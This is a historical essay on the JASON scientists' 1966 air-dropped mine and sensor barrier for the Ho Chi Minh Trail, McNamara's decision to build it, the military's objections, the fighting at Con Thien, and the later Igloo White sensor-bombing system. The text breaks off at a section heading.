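The JASON scientists rounded this to 50,000 mines per square kilometer, or one for every 20 square meters. A person taking the shortest route across would walk through about 2.5 kilometers of mines.

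To estimate the chance of getting across, picture the ground that the walker's feet actually touch as one narrow ribbon. The average number of mines on the ribbon is the density of the mines times the ribbon's length and width. When mines fall at random, the chance that the ribbon contains none is

chance of crossing untouched = e^−(density × path length × effective width)

where e is about 2.718. Jacobs (1979), in *A Model for the Defense of a Mine Field*, used the same formula for tanks.

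Deitchman and colleagues gave only the result, a power of e. In the machine-readable text of the declassified copy, the exponent has lost its punctuation, so it could be −3.5 or −35. An exponent of −3.5 gives a walker a 3 percent chance of crossing, while −35 gives practically none.

The intended exponent must be 3.5, not 35, given the size of a human foot. Fifty thousand mines per square kilometer times 2.5 kilometers is 125,000 mines per kilometer of width, so an exponent of 3.5 requires an effective width of 2.8 centimeters. Someone who takes 75-centimeter steps in shoes with soles of about 210 square centimeters touches, on average, a strip 210 ÷ 75 = 2.8 centimeters wide. An exponent of 35 would require soles ten times as large.

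The 3 percent figure applies to one person walking, without looking for mines, through a minefield where every mine works and none has been cleared. Men who followed in a leader's footsteps would face much better odds, because the leader would already have set off most of the mines in their way.

Aircraft would also drop 25 million button bomblets a month. These aspirin-sized charges were meant to make a loud noise when stepped on, but were not supposed to injure anyone wearing shoes. They would be spread over the same 250 square kilometers as the Gravel, but twice as densely, and the authors estimated that a walker had about a 5 percent chance of crossing without a detonation.

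### From a footstep to an air strike

The sensor was a modified sonobuoy, a floating device that the Navy dropped into the sea to listen for submarines. The Navy was testing a version with an ordinary microphone instead of the underwater one. It would hang in the treetops from a parachute or stick in the ground on a spike, and noise would trigger its radio. Aircraft could pick up the signal from 25 to 30 miles away. The battery would last about two weeks.

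Suppose 40 soldiers set out along one of the two main trails. For 20 kilometers, the trail runs through a strip one kilometer wide that contains 100 sensors in 17 rows, with five or six sensors per row and 1.2 kilometers between rows. The soldiers step on button bomblets, and a sensor can detect the explosions from about 200 feet. If every man met fresh bomblets at the density planned for the minefield, the platoon would set off about six while crossing the range of one sensor. The operators were to wait for a pattern of explosions, so a single explosion would not trigger a strike.

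A P-2, a Navy patrol bomber that could stay up for 12 hours, circles overhead and receives the signals. Its crew can tell from which sensors are transmitting where the soldiers are, to within an area 1.2 kilometers long and 0.4 kilometers wide. The crew drops Gravel around them to pin them down and calls for a strike. The attacking aircraft flies first to the P-2 and then to the coordinates the P-2's crew provides. By day, the pilot looks for a smoke marker and the sensors' parachutes in the treetops. At night, he relies on flares and on radar echoes from the metal-coated parachutes.

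Since the pilot would probably never see the soldiers, he needed a weapon that covered the whole area. The JASON scientists chose the SADEYE cluster bomb. Each one scattered about 600 bomblets in a ring 800 feet across, with few landing in the middle 400 feet, and so covered about 0.035 square kilometers. Their totals imply 18 cluster bombs for each strike on a trail, enough to cover about 0.63 square kilometers with a little to spare for overlap. The bomblets would fall indiscriminately on soldiers and on the local people whom the North Vietnamese hired or forced to work as porters.

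At 7,000 soldiers a month, about 233 would arrive each day, or nearly six platoons of 40. The JASON scientists therefore planned for six strikes a day, which would use about 3,250 cluster bombs a month.

The JASON scientists also planned to place 200 sensors in the mined valleys to catch anyone trying to open a new route. They expected the patrol crews to detect such an attempt within two days.

### The roads

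The system against trucks was simpler, since trucks make plenty of noise on their own. Aircraft would drop a sensor about every mile along four stretches of main road, each about 130 kilometers long, and one patrol plane would listen over each stretch. The sensors could pick up a truck from 2,000 feet away. This left gaps between their ranges, but a standard convoy of ten trucks was about 2,000 feet long, which was longer than the gaps, so at least one sensor should detect part of it at any moment.

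At two tons a truck, 180 tons of supplies a day meant 90 trucks, or nine convoys. Each convoy would draw one F-4 fighter-bomber with 24 cluster bombs:

9 strikes × 24 bombs × 30 days = 6,480 cluster bombs a month

The authors rounded this to 6,500. The number would rise to 10,800 if traffic reached 300 tons a day, the level the September intelligence study estimated for the previous year. They also calculated that doing the same job with ordinary 750-pound bombs would take about 200 times as many bombs and sorties, because each bomb covered such a small area.

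At dusk the patrol planes would scatter Gravel mines along random stretches of road to slow the convoys and make drivers afraid to leave their trucks. The mines would become harmless after 24 hours so that friendly ground teams could enter the area. Photo-reconnaissance planes would cover the whole barrier at least once a week to look for new roads and porters' trails. The JASON scientists thought finding enough first-rate photo interpreters would be one of the hardest requirements to meet.

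### Supplies and cost

Deitchman and colleagues estimated that the initial system would need the following:

| | Against soldiers | Against trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed traffic | 7,000 soldiers a month | 180 tons a day |
| Air strikes | 6 a day | 9 a day |
| Gravel mines | 13 million a month | 5 million a month |
| Button bomblets | 25 million a month | None |
| Acoustic sensors | 800 a month | 800 a month |
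| SADEYE cluster bombs | About 3,250 a month | About 6,500 a month |
| P-2 patrol aircraft | 34 | 34 |
| Operating cost | $340 million a year | $400 million a year |

The authors rounded the total up to about $800 million a year. Their figures work out to about $1 per Gravel mine and $4,000 per cluster bomb, and these two weapons accounted for more than nine-tenths of the cost. The sensors, which later gave the project its reputation as an electronic barrier, were cheap by comparison. The estimate left out new factories, equipment development and modification, aircraft purchases, and aircraft shot down by the enemy.

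Manufacturers were far from able to supply these quantities. They were making 500 to 1,000 SADEYEs a month, and the barrier would use nearly 10,000. Gravel production depended on lead azide, a sensitive explosive, and the government would have to open more plants to make enough of it.

### Why three in ten might be enough

The JASON scientists designed the strikes to kill or destroy about 30 percent of the moving targets. They assumed that the North Vietnamese would not continue to "run the gauntlet" with losses that high.

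Much depended on this assumption, the least technical in the plan. If Hanoi had kept sending 7,000 soldiers a month down the main trails, a 30 percent loss would have left 4,900 to reach the South, more than the low estimate of the existing flow. The scientists who studied the bombing that summer had found no sign that it was weakening Hanoi's will, so there was little reason to assume that losses on the trail would.

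Trucks were a better target for this kind of attrition. At the design rate, about 126 tons of supplies a day would still have arrived, and the JASON scientists thought the large regular units might need as little as 10 tons. But the North Vietnamese would have lost 27 trucks a day from a fleet of only 600 in Laos. They would have had to replace the whole fleet about every three weeks or find another way to move the supplies.

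All these figures assumed that the enemy took no countermeasures. The authors knew that he would.

### The "battle of the barrier"

The JASON scientists wrote in the first paragraph of their summary that the initial system might work for only a few months, and they advised against building it unless improvements were already on the way. In what they called a "battle of the barrier," the United States would keep adding new mines and sensors, so that each time the North Vietnamese learned to beat one version, they would face another.

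The JASON scientists listed many ways the North Vietnamese might counter the barrier. Soldiers could walk singly instead of in platoons, which would make them poor targets for cluster bombs but harder to guide and discipline. The North Vietnamese could also send porters ahead to set off the mines, lay a bamboo walkway over them, or dig foxholes along the trail. They could fire mortars into the minefield to imitate the sound of people stepping on mines and draw strikes onto empty ground. If they swept up the button bomblets, the sensors would probably no longer detect people on foot.

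The JASON scientists had specific answers to some of these moves, such as bomblets with different fuzes to reach men in foxholes. For others, they could only argue that the trick would be difficult to keep up. For example, faking mine explosions across the whole field for weeks would be hard, but if it worked, the Americans would run out of air strikes.

The truck drivers had good options too. If all 90 trucks drove alone, they would present up to 90 targets a day instead of nine, and their positions would be less certain. Drivers could run one truck up and down the road to confuse the listeners, or leave engines running beside the sensors to drown out real traffic. The JASON scientists had little doubt that the North could give up trucks and move everything by bicycle and on men's backs if it had to, and the barrier against walkers might then have to grow at great expense.

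The JASON scientists worried most about anti-aircraft guns. American losses over Laos were low, about one aircraft for every 1,000 sorties, but the patrol planes flew at only 160 knots, and a gun crew could fake sensor signals to lure them into an ambush. The scientists thought such ambushes were probably the most effective countermeasure and admitted that the problem needed much more thought. One remedy they suggested was to have the patrol planes relay the signals from a distance to a ground station, where a computer would process them. They also suggested mines with tripwires, which would be harder to clear, and sensors that would detect ground vibrations. Most of the better equipment was at least 18 months to two years away.

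The first version might have failed even without enemy countermeasures. The JASON scientists did not know whether Gravel mines would fall through the jungle canopy, survive a month in the damp, or be spread evenly enough by aircraft. The forest on the South Vietnamese side rose 80 to 90 feet and was often dense down to the ground. If half the mines stayed in the trees, the exponent would fall from 3.5 to 1.75, and a walker's chance of crossing would rise from 3 percent to 17 percent.

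Once the equipment was ready, the military could lay the whole barrier within two weeks. Surprise was essential, because if the military tried out small quantities of mines first, the North Vietnamese would learn how to clear them before the full barrier was in place. This advice was awkward for armed services that would want to test an unproven system before relying on it, though the scientists did recommend experiments on similar terrain elsewhere.

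### Ways around

A barrier that worked would have encouraged the North Vietnamese to go around it. The JASON scientists thought Hanoi could probably smuggle 100 men a day ashore in the fishing fleet. That would be 3,000 a month, or two-thirds of the low estimate for infiltration along the trail. The US Navy was patrolling the coast, but it did not search every boat, and forged papers could fool the crews that checked licenses. If the regular units really needed only 10 tons a day, one shipload a month would supply them, provided they could move the goods from the beach to the Highlands.

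Cambodia offered another route. A ship could bring in weapons among ordinary cargo, and American forces could do nothing about it there. The JASON scientists had heard that American forces did not even photograph Cambodian territory from the air. Thousands of soldiers would be harder to hide than weapons, so Hanoi would need the Cambodian government's cooperation to move them through the country.

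North Vietnamese and allied Laotian forces also held Thakhek, a town on the Mekong north of the barrier. They could send men and supplies down the river from there by night, or they could push the Laotian army out of the plain and reopen the supply lines on easier ground to the west. Pushing the army out would have widened the war, and the barrier might have given Hanoi an excuse to do it.

An excuse mattered because Laos was officially neutral under the Geneva agreements of 1962. North Vietnam had never publicly admitted sending troops through the country, and the United States had not acknowledged the full extent of its operations against them. By one account, American actions there had to remain deniable so that the Soviet Union could overlook them.

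Ground teams could have placed anti-vehicle mines in the roads much more accurately than aircraft, but the operation had to be deniable and using such teams routinely would have been too conspicuous. The plan therefore relied on bombing the convoys. Yet a barrier that consumed millions of mines a month would also be hard to deny. The study listed this among the drawbacks of its preferred location and offered no solution.

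### How would anyone know?

The JASON scientists estimated that communist forces had about 100,000 soldiers in the South, who would take 20 months to replace at 5,000 new arrivals a month. The communists also had stockpiles of unknown size. Even a perfect barrier might therefore show no effect on the battlefield for months. American officials might lose patience and abandon a system that was working, or Hanoi might shift to other routes that the Americans would notice only once they were well established.

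The JASON scientists wanted patrols south of the barrier and truck counts on the roads before anyone laid a mine, to provide a baseline for later comparison. But they considered the trail watchers' reports on troops unreliable, and those reports covered only a small sample. The bombing study had faulted the government for measuring destruction without finding out whether it changed anything, and the government could easily make the same mistake with the barrier.

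Deitchman recalled in 2003 that the scientists had given McNamara odds of about one in twenty that the barrier would succeed. The 1966 text contains no such figure, and its tone is more hopeful. The scientists were not sure that the barrier would be nearly impenetrable, but they thought it was a good candidate for the foundation of a system that would make it much harder for Hanoi to keep expanding the war. Both assessments may have been sincere, since one in twenty could have been the chance of sealing the routes completely, while the written claim was about slowing traffic.

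The scientists recommended that McNamara first set up a task force to learn more about the trail, test the components and draw up a detailed design. The task force would move toward deployment after a few months only if the prospects still looked good. The equipment would have to come from the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, and the scientists doubted that separate organizations would give the work the same priority or meet a common schedule, so they urged that one central authority direct all three services.

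## How did McNamara decide on the barrier, and what did the military make of it?

McNamara started the barrier project sixteen days after the scientists briefed him. They presented their conclusions to him and McNaughton in Washington on August 30, 1966. On September 6 the two officials flew to Massachusetts to discuss the plan in more detail at Zacharias's house on Cape Cod. On September 15 McNamara put Army Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird in charge of building the system.

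Deitchman was at both meetings. In Washington, he recalled, McNamara remarked that the money spent on bombing, and on research into bombing in bad weather, did not seem to be producing results. The barrier was something new to try. On Cape Cod they talked at length about how the North Vietnamese might respond, and McNamara said he liked the idea enough to risk it, although the scientists had put the odds of success at about one in twenty. If Deitchman remembered the odds correctly, McNamara was ready to spend close to a billion dollars a year on something unlikely to work, which would be easier to understand if he wanted the barrier to do more than seal the border.

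McNaughton's diary suggests that McNamara wanted a barrier months before the scientists designed one. Basha i Novosejt (2019), in *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968*, quotes an entry in which McNamara bounced around the room, compared maps of Southeast Asia with maps of the Iron Curtain, and offered to build an impassable barrier for $2 billion. McNaughton wrote that in the spring of 1966 McNamara's office welcomed the project partly because the military rejected it "with enthusiasm" and partly because it would probably provoke debate. Basha i Novosejt concludes that McNamara hoped to force a discussion of whether the bombing was worth its cost. The diary is better evidence than a recollection from 2003.

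Before flying to Massachusetts, McNamara asked General Wheeler to get the views of the other chiefs and of the commanders in the field. Admiral Sharp's hostile reply came on September 13, and McNamara appointed Starbird two days later. No surviving document shows that McNamara had formally raised the project with President Johnson by then, though they had probably discussed it.

Starbird already ran the Defense Communications Agency. His new organization, Joint Task Force 728, belonged to the Pentagon's research directorate and used the cover name Defense Communications Planning Group. The scientists had urged McNamara to put all three services under one authority, and he came close to doing so for equipment. But Starbird commanded no troops or aircraft in Vietnam. From October his main job was to obtain mines and sensors and deliver them to Westmoreland's headquarters, which planned how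 to use them. This gave the field commanders considerable freedom to change the design.

### The October memorandum

McNamara flew to Vietnam on October 10 and put the barrier first on the agenda for his talks there. He reported his conclusions on October 14 in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. He saw no reasonable way to end the war soon. North Vietnam appeared able to replace its losses, and the effort to bring the countryside under Saigon's control had, if anything, gone backward. Since Hanoi was trying to wait the Americans out, he wanted a level of effort the United States could credibly keep up indefinitely.

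McNamara made five recommendations: limit US forces to 470,000 (Sharp had asked for 570,000 by the end of 1967), build the barrier, stop increasing the bombing of the North, put more effort into the countryside, and press for negotiations.

The barrier in the memorandum already differed from the scientists' design. In the west, mainly in Laos, McNamara kept the air-dropped mines and the sensors that would guide air strikes. In the east, from the sea across the neck of South Vietnam, he now proposed fences, wire, artillery and mobile troops. The scientists had treated a manned fence near the coast as optional, but McNamara made it half of the project, partly to block new infiltration routes through the DMZ. He put the cost at about $1 billion and wanted 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers to build and maintain the barrier, all of whom would have to come out of the 470,000.

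McNamara admitted that the barrier might not be fully effective at first, but he thought that even the threat of its becoming effective could change the war. He also thought the barrier would show the world that the United States wanted only to protect the South.

McNamara argued that more bombing would bring diminishing returns. Attack sorties against the North had risen from about 4,000 a month at the end of 1965 to 12,000. Hanoi had already assigned some 300,000 people to keep its transport routes open, and further raids would hardly change that number. For every 1,000 sorties, the US lost four men and four aircraft and spent $20 million. At 12,000 sorties a month, it was losing 48 aircraft and spending $240 million, so four months of bombing cost roughly as much as a year of the barrier. The CIA, which left out the upkeep of air bases and carriers, put the direct cost of Rolling Thunder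 at about $1.25 billion for 1966. By that measure, a year of the barrier would cost four-fifths as much as a year of bombing.

An appendix quoted the scientists' bombing study and two intelligence reports. In one of these, from March 1966, the CIA had already said that air attacks almost certainly could not meaningfully reduce the essential flow of men and supplies. In the passage McNamara chose, the scientists said they were surprised at how far the intelligence agencies agreed. Johnson therefore received their findings as support for a view already common inside the government.

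Although the scientists' argument might have led him further, McNamara asked for a ceiling on the bombing rather than a cut, and wanted to keep the campaign as a bargaining chip. He suggested that Johnson consider stopping it at a carefully chosen time, either in all of the North or only around Hanoi and Haiphong. In a draft memorandum that November, he called a substantial bombing campaign against supply routes necessary and worthwhile because it forced trucks to travel at night and limited the size of the force Hanoi could support. But the bombing had achieved this in 1965 with fewer than half as many sorties.

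### The commanders' objections

In his reply of September 13, Sharp concluded that the barrier was impracticable. He said it would require combat troops before, during and after construction, as well as engineering work, and would strain ports and roads that were already overloaded. He had made largely the same arguments against a manned wall in April.

Sharp had a stronger objection to the new design. In the same reply, as summarized in the U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in Vietnam Fighting the North Vietnamese 1967*, he conceded that an air-laid barrier might be technically feasible but doubted that it would hinder infiltration even at the start. An obstacle that nobody tended on the ground would be easy to breach. George Carver, a CIA official with no troops or budget at stake, reached a similar conclusion in October, writing that air attacks on the routes in Laos would not effectively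 check infiltration without action on the ground.

The Joint Chiefs accepted the idea of a single project manager, but their first concern was money. They expected the very substantial cost to come out of the services' existing resources, at the expense of important programs. In their response to McNamara's October memorandum, they repeated this concern but endorsed the barrier in principle.

The chiefs were much angrier about the bombing. On the day McNamara signed his memorandum, they sent him a formal dissent and asked him to pass it to the president. They called the air campaign an "integral and indispensable part" of the war effort and, along with the troops in the South, one of Johnson's two trump cards. They wrote that earlier pauses had gone badly and that Hanoi would take another as a sign of weak resolve. They asked Johnson to open more of the Hanoi and Haiphong areas to attack,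 including power plants, a steel plant, port facilities, and locks and dams. The Pentagon historians read the dissent as a statement for the record, meant to show later that the chiefs had done their duty.

McNaughton talked to Westmoreland in late October, during an allied conference in Manila. He reported that the general was fighting the barrier less but obviously feared that its main purpose was to justify ending Rolling Thunder, an idea that made him "shudder." The suspicion was reasonable, because Fisher and the scientists had both meant a barrier to replace the bombing of the North, and McNamara had just proposed it together with a ceiling on the bombing. But Westmoreland was vague about what heavier bombing would achieve. When McNaughton asked how much the extra targets would reduce supplies to the South, Westmoreland said that the bombing was Sharp's responsibility and that he had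 not spent much time on it.

The chiefs turned more sharply against the barrier in November, after McNamara's analysts compared the cost of more bombing with its results. The analysts estimated that Sharp's plans for 1967 would cost $1.1 billion, lose 230 aircraft and do negligible damage. The chiefs replied that nobody had done a cost study of the barrier, that its effectiveness was seriously in doubt, and that it might cost more than $1.1 billion. They also argued that the bombing should be judged by how much infiltration there would have been without it. Both points were fair, but nobody could apply that test to the bombing or the barrier.

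### The bombing after the decision

Johnson waited until after the congressional elections of November 8 and then largely sided with McNamara. On November 11 McNamara told the chiefs that they would get about 470,000 troops and no increase in sorties against the North. Only B-52 sorties would increase, from 600 a month to 800 in February. The bombing was now capped, but at about 12,000 sorties a month, three times the rate of a year earlier.

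The ceiling limited the number of flights but not their targets. In early December, aircraft attacked a rail yard and a vehicle depot close to Hanoi. The raids caused an international outcry over civilian casualties and damaged an attempt to open peace talks through Poland. On December 23, Washington banned attacks within ten nautical miles of Hanoi without the president's approval.

McNamara's office continued to link the barrier to an end to the bombing. *The Air War in North Vietnam*, a volume of the Pentagon Papers, reproduces a handwritten plan from McNaughton's files for the truce at Tet, the lunar new year, in February 1967. Its unknown author proposed telling Hanoi that the bombing would stop at Tet and not resume. Meanwhile, the Pentagon would speed up work on the barrier. According to a note in the margin, McNamara had seen and approved the plan. But North Vietnam used the truce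 to move supplies south on an unprecedented scale, and Johnson resumed the bombing after six days.

Not all the intelligence agencies favored shifting the bombing toward the infiltration routes. In January 1967 the CIA assessed the likely effects of bombing only Laos and the southern panhandle of North Vietnam. It expected the flow of men and supplies to continue and Hanoi to take the change as a victory. It considered an unlimited campaign against transport, ports and industry the most promising of the options it examined, but thought that bombing modern industry alone would not bring Hanoi to the negotiating table. The scientists had been more skeptical about what heavier bombing could do.

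*The Air War in North Vietnam* describes the first seven months of 1967 as a running battle inside the administration. In January, Sharp asked to destroy the military and industrial base around Hanoi and Haiphong. Johnson continued the existing program, then gradually added targets in the spring, and the escalation leveled off again in July. In August Senator John Stennis, whose subcommittee on military preparedness was sympathetic to the chiefs, held hearings on the air war. *The Air War in North Vietnam* credits Stennis with forcing an escalation, and Washington approved more targets that month and again in the fall. General Wallace Greene, the commandant of the Marine Corps, told the subcommittee in August that he had opposed the barrier from the beginning.

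The large reductions in bombing came in 1968, for other reasons. At the end of January, communist forces attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. McNamara left office in February, and the new secretary, Clark Clifford, led a review of the whole war. On March 31 Johnson stopped the bombing of most of North Vietnam and announced that he would not run again. He ended the rest at the end of October. The barrier had operated at the same time as Rolling Thunder for most of its existence, and there is little sign that progress on it led Johnson to stop the bombing.

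### Westmoreland's line

Westmoreland did much to shape the ground barrier in McNamara's October memorandum. On October 3 he gave his staff six days to study ways of defending the area below the DMZ, and on October 11 he took their proposal to McNamara. According to *U.S. Marines in Vietnam*, the Marine Corps' official history of 1968, Westmoreland had doubts about any fixed barrier because the North Vietnamese could choose when and where to attack it and would find simple ways around it. But he had been considering a line of strong points that would steer them into corridors where artillery, aircraft and mobile troops could hit them, and Starbird's project gave him a chance to build it.

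Others had proposed similar lines before. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, had wanted a row of concrete strong points below the DMZ in the late 1950s, and in early 1965 the Army's chief of staff proposed holding the area with four divisions. Westmoreland fitted his version to the terrain. On the coastal plain, a cleared strip up to 1,000 meters wide would contain barbed wire, mines, sensors and watchtowers. In the mountains farther west, where a continuous line made little sense, about 20 outposts would block the valleys. The decision to put so much of the effort into a manned obstacle was his own, and McNamara was receptive to it.

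Between September and November 1966, the Air Staff worked with the other services to develop its own concept, "Combat Beaver," for supporting the barrier from the air (Van Staaveren 1968, *USAF Plans and Operations*). By the end of the year, each service was adapting the project to its usual way of fighting.

The Marines, who held the northern provinces, opposed the barrier. Their commander in Vietnam, Lieutenant General Lewis Walt, told the division preparing the plan to begin it by stating that his command disagreed with the idea. Major General Wood Kyle, who led the division, argued that with the troops needed to man a barrier, he could block infiltration using mobile patrols instead. The National Museum of the Marine Corps' *War Along the DMZ* records that Walt also complained he already had too few troops to spare any for the job.

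Some of the opposition was about strategy. Greene and other senior Marines wanted heavier air strikes on the North, a blockade of its ports, and more effort to secure the villages of the South. A static line along the DMZ took troops away from the villages. Their practical objection was strong regardless of the merits of that strategy. Sharp added another in February 1967, when he told the chiefs that infiltration through the area of the proposed line was too small to justify the effort.

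McNamara went ahead anyway, and in December 1966 he told Starbird to have materials for the line in South Vietnam by July. He wanted part of it working by November 1, 1967. Westmoreland's planners avoided the word "barrier" because it suggested something impregnable. They estimated that an effective system across northern South Vietnam would take at least another division and an armored cavalry regiment, and that even the eastern section would require an extra brigade or a Marine regiment.

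Those troops did not arrive in time. Early plans had assigned a South Vietnamese regiment to the coast and a South Korean division to the mountains, but on April 19, 1967, Westmoreland gave the first part of the job to the Marines. Walt protested that the work would tie down his entire 3rd Marine Division and almost immediately end its offensive operations near the DMZ, but Westmoreland had nobody else to send. The shortage went back to McNamara's October memorandum, which had proposed both a manned barrier and a limit on the troops available for it.

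In April, Marine bulldozers began clearing a strip between Gio Linh, near the coast, and a low hill called Con Thien. South Vietnam's prime minister, Nguyen Cao Ky, announced the barrier, apparently without consulting the American commanders. *Ky Plans Fortified Frontier Barrier*, a newspaper report that month, noted that the main infiltration routes lay in the mountains beyond the barrier's western end. In late May, Marines and South Vietnamese troops cleared the area of civilians, and the population of a resettlement camp at Cam Lo grew to more than 11,000.

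The Marines' June plan called for six strong points and three larger bases behind them, all to be finished by July 1968. By mid-September 1967 they had cleared 13 kilometers (about 8 miles), less than a fifth of the 45 miles between the coast and Laos. The Americans had started with the section the scientists had considered optional, and it needed the troops and construction Sharp had warned about.

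The project's name changed several times, mainly for secrecy. It began as Practice Nine. That name partly leaked in June 1967, so the military used Illinois City until July 14. From then on, the strong-point line was called Dye Marker and the air-supported part in Laos was called Muscle Shoals.

### Con Thien

Con Thien, a hill two miles south of the DMZ, was only about 160 meters high, but from the top Marines could see the whole area, including their supply base at Dong Ha, ten miles away. North Vietnamese gunners north of the DMZ could hit both the hill and the base. In July 1967 they used heavy artillery to support an infantry attack near Con Thien. The Marines beat back the attack in some of their hardest fighting of the war.

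Long (2016), in *Hill of Angels*, a Marine history of the battle, says that the North Vietnamese wanted to attack before the line became too strong. Lieutenant General Victor Krulak, who commanded the Marines in the Pacific, thought that Hanoi wanted to draw American troops under its guns, where it could kill them even if its own losses were heavy. The line's location would have suited that purpose by keeping Marines within range. Either way, as Major General Rathvon Tompkins, a later commander of the 3rd Marine Division, pointed out, a system meant to catch infiltrators now faced whole divisions with first-class artillery.

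The same battalions had to fight, guard the engineers and fill sandbags. Lieutenant Colonel Lee Bendell, whose battalion was at Con Thien in late summer, recalled that his men would rather go on patrol than build bunkers under shellfire. In August Walt's successor, Lieutenant General Robert Cushman, told Westmoreland that his troops could not hold the front and build the line behind it at the same time. On September 3, shells blew up the ammunition dump at Dong Ha, damaged 17 helicopters and wounded 77 people.

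On September 7, Westmoreland asked the Marines how many men they would lose if they finished the obstacles. The same day in Washington, McNamara announced the barrier to the press. *The Story Behind the McNamara Line* (Brush, 1996) says he described an electronic barrier below the DMZ that would sound an alarm when the enemy crossed it, so that aircraft and artillery could respond. This was the eastern part of the barrier. The part in Laos, which was closer to what the scientists had designed, was still secret, and Westmoreland had told Walt not to discuss it with the South Vietnamese.

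The Marines replied on September 10 that they expected the work to take 29 days, with 672 Americans and 112 South Vietnamese killed and more than 4,400 men wounded. They based the estimate on their earlier losses and raised it to allow for the enemy's growing artillery. They had wanted to stop building the line all along, which is a reason for some caution about these casualty figures, but they suffered 956 casualties in the DMZ area that September.

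On September 13 Westmoreland suspended work on the continuous obstacle until the fighting died down. The Marines would finish only the strong points and bases. Enemy fire was clearly the cause, although the Marines, given their opposition, must have welcomed the change. At a White House meeting that month, McNamara said that the barrier would take another three to six months to start working and that he wanted it operational by November. A note to the State Department's *Notes of Meeting* cites a September 20 memorandum in which Paul Warnke, McNaughton's successor, told McNamara of Westmoreland's decision to postpone, to which Sharp had agreed.

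The line was hard to abandon once it was public. On September 23 Krulak considered pulling the Marines back out of range of the guns and judged the move tactically sound. He rejected it partly because it would mean giving up the line, now an official American and South Vietnamese project, and nobody could present that as progress.

Some of the heaviest rain in years fell that autumn, flooding trenches, washing away bunkers and turning the road to Con Thien into mud. Untreated timbers and sandbags rotted. Westmoreland accepted that weather and late deliveries had caused delays, but he also blamed the Marines. In October he told Cushman to make the project his top priority after combat emergencies. The two headquarters then quarreled about how to build bunkers. Brigadier General Louis Metzger, assistant commander of the 3rd Marine Division, suspected the Army of trying to make the Marines look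 incompetent. Colonel John Studt, another Marine officer, later wrote that Westmoreland had been absolutely right and that Marines had no idea how to build a good bunker.

By the end of 1967 the Marines had spent 757,520 man-days on the line and its security. Most of the strong points were finished, but the sensors, wire and mines meant to connect them were not in place. On January 20, 1968, as North Vietnamese forces gathered in the northern provinces, Cushman and Westmoreland suspended installation of the obstacle, and it never regained its priority. In 1967 Cushman had hoped the finished line would free his troops for other work. He later said that he "just quit" building it, and by 1981 he was calling the whole idea stupid.

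### Khe Sanh and Laos

The air-supported barrier had developed separately under the Seventh Air Force, which ran Air Force operations from South Vietnam. It was still being planned in July 1967, but this was not a serious delay, since the scientists had expected even the first version to take about a year.

Muscle Shoals had one component for detecting people and another for detecting trucks. In early 1968 a North Vietnamese force surrounded the Marine base at Khe Sanh, near the Laotian border. Westmoreland had intended the base as the western anchor of his strong points. The military put the component for detecting people around the base, where the sensors helped the Marines find targets. Deitchman recalled that the base's artillery officer already knew the system because he had heard the scientists explain it on a visit to Santa Barbara in 1966. Deitchman had carried messages from McNamara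 to Westmoreland about using the barrier.

The enemy's siege forced this change, and the sensors were easy to move because they did not depend on a fixed line. But equipment meant to detect soldiers walking through the jungle was now helping to defend an American base. In Laos, the military concentrated on trucks, which were easier to detect than men on foot. The operation there was renamed Igloo White in June 1968.

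## Did the sensor and bombing system stop the flow of men and supplies?

Igloo White did not stop the traffic through Laos. In March 1972, after more than three years of sensor-guided bombing, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, heavy artillery and enough supplies for weeks of intense fighting. How much the bombing reduced the flow is much harder to establish, because most of the evidence came from pilots' reports and the sensors.

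### From a sensor to an air strike

Aircraft dropped two main types of sensor beside known roads, usually in strings of six to eight. The acoustic type hung in the trees from a parachute, much as the scientists had planned. The seismic type buried its nose in the soil and detected vibrations from passing trucks. It became the most widely used type, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On later acoustic models, operators could switch the microphone on by radio, which saved the battery for the hours when trucks usually moved.

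An EC-121, a large propeller plane full of radio equipment, circled overhead and relayed the signals to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand near the Laotian border. The scientists had suggested such a ground station to keep slow patrol planes away from anti-aircraft guns. A computer at the center stored the signals and gave analysts a new printout every five minutes. When the signals looked like a convoy, the analysts alerted a flying command post, and a controller on board called in an air strike.

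*The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, describes a visit to the center in May 1968 by Leonard Sullivan, a Pentagon research official. Sullivan listened through a sensor's microphone to people talking in a suspected truck park. He found it as hard to resist the center as to be "an agnostic in the Cathedral of Notre Dame." But he noticed that the North Vietnamese seemed in no hurry to respond, and he wondered whether the attacks on trucks were slowing their supplies.

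The signals arrived within minutes, but a strike depended on finding a free aircraft. When Deitchman visited in March 1968, officers told him that air strikes followed only about 15 percent of the detections. The surveillance center had no aircraft of its own. General William Momyer, commander of the Seventh Air Force, refused to assign it any because he wanted to be able to send every plane wherever it was needed. Deitchman complained that the center had become just a sophisticated way to find targets for ordinary air strikes. From the fall of 1968, aircraft sent to certain parts of the trail took their orders from the center, which brought the system closer to the scientists' design.

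Few of the possible targets identified in the system's first four months were attacked. From December 1967 through March 1968, the center nominated 4,665 possible targets. Nobody checked roughly half of them because of bad weather, a shortage of aircraft and more urgent battles. Aircrews confirmed 547 targets, or 12 percent, made 282 attacks and claimed 384 trucks. On some nights that winter, observers in aircraft saw 150 to 250 trucks on the roads, so the four-month claim equaled about two busy nights' traffic.

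Nalty puts the cost of the surveillance equipment at $1.68 billion, with another $450 million for laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft. He says the system cost about $200 million a year to run, but also that operating it cost at least as much as setting it up. That would be $2 billion, twice the total for five years at $200 million. Other estimates are about $1 billion a year. These probably include the air strikes, which cost roughly $18 million a week, so they are the fairest comparison with the scientists' estimate of $800 million.

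### The soldiers on the trail

The half of the system meant to catch soldiers on foot never worked in Laos. Rain and humidity quickly ruined both the noise-making charges and a slightly larger mine that could wound, a risk the scientists had seen in 1966. Colonel Roland McCoskrie, who commanded an air wing at Nakhon Phanom, demonstrated the problem by driving a staff car over mines that had lain in the open, and none went off.

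Better mines would not have been enough, because the center knew too little about the foot trails to place sensors along them. It could not plan systematic attacks on the trails until late 1971. Even then, the bombing of infiltrating troops produced little evidence beyond secondary explosions. In 1972 General Lucius Clay, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, wrote that air-dropped sensors "are not effective against personnel." In one year around 1970, about 80,000 North Vietnamese soldiers made the trip south, or nearly 7,000 a month, the number the scientists had designed the barrier to stop.

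### Khe Sanh and the Senate hearings

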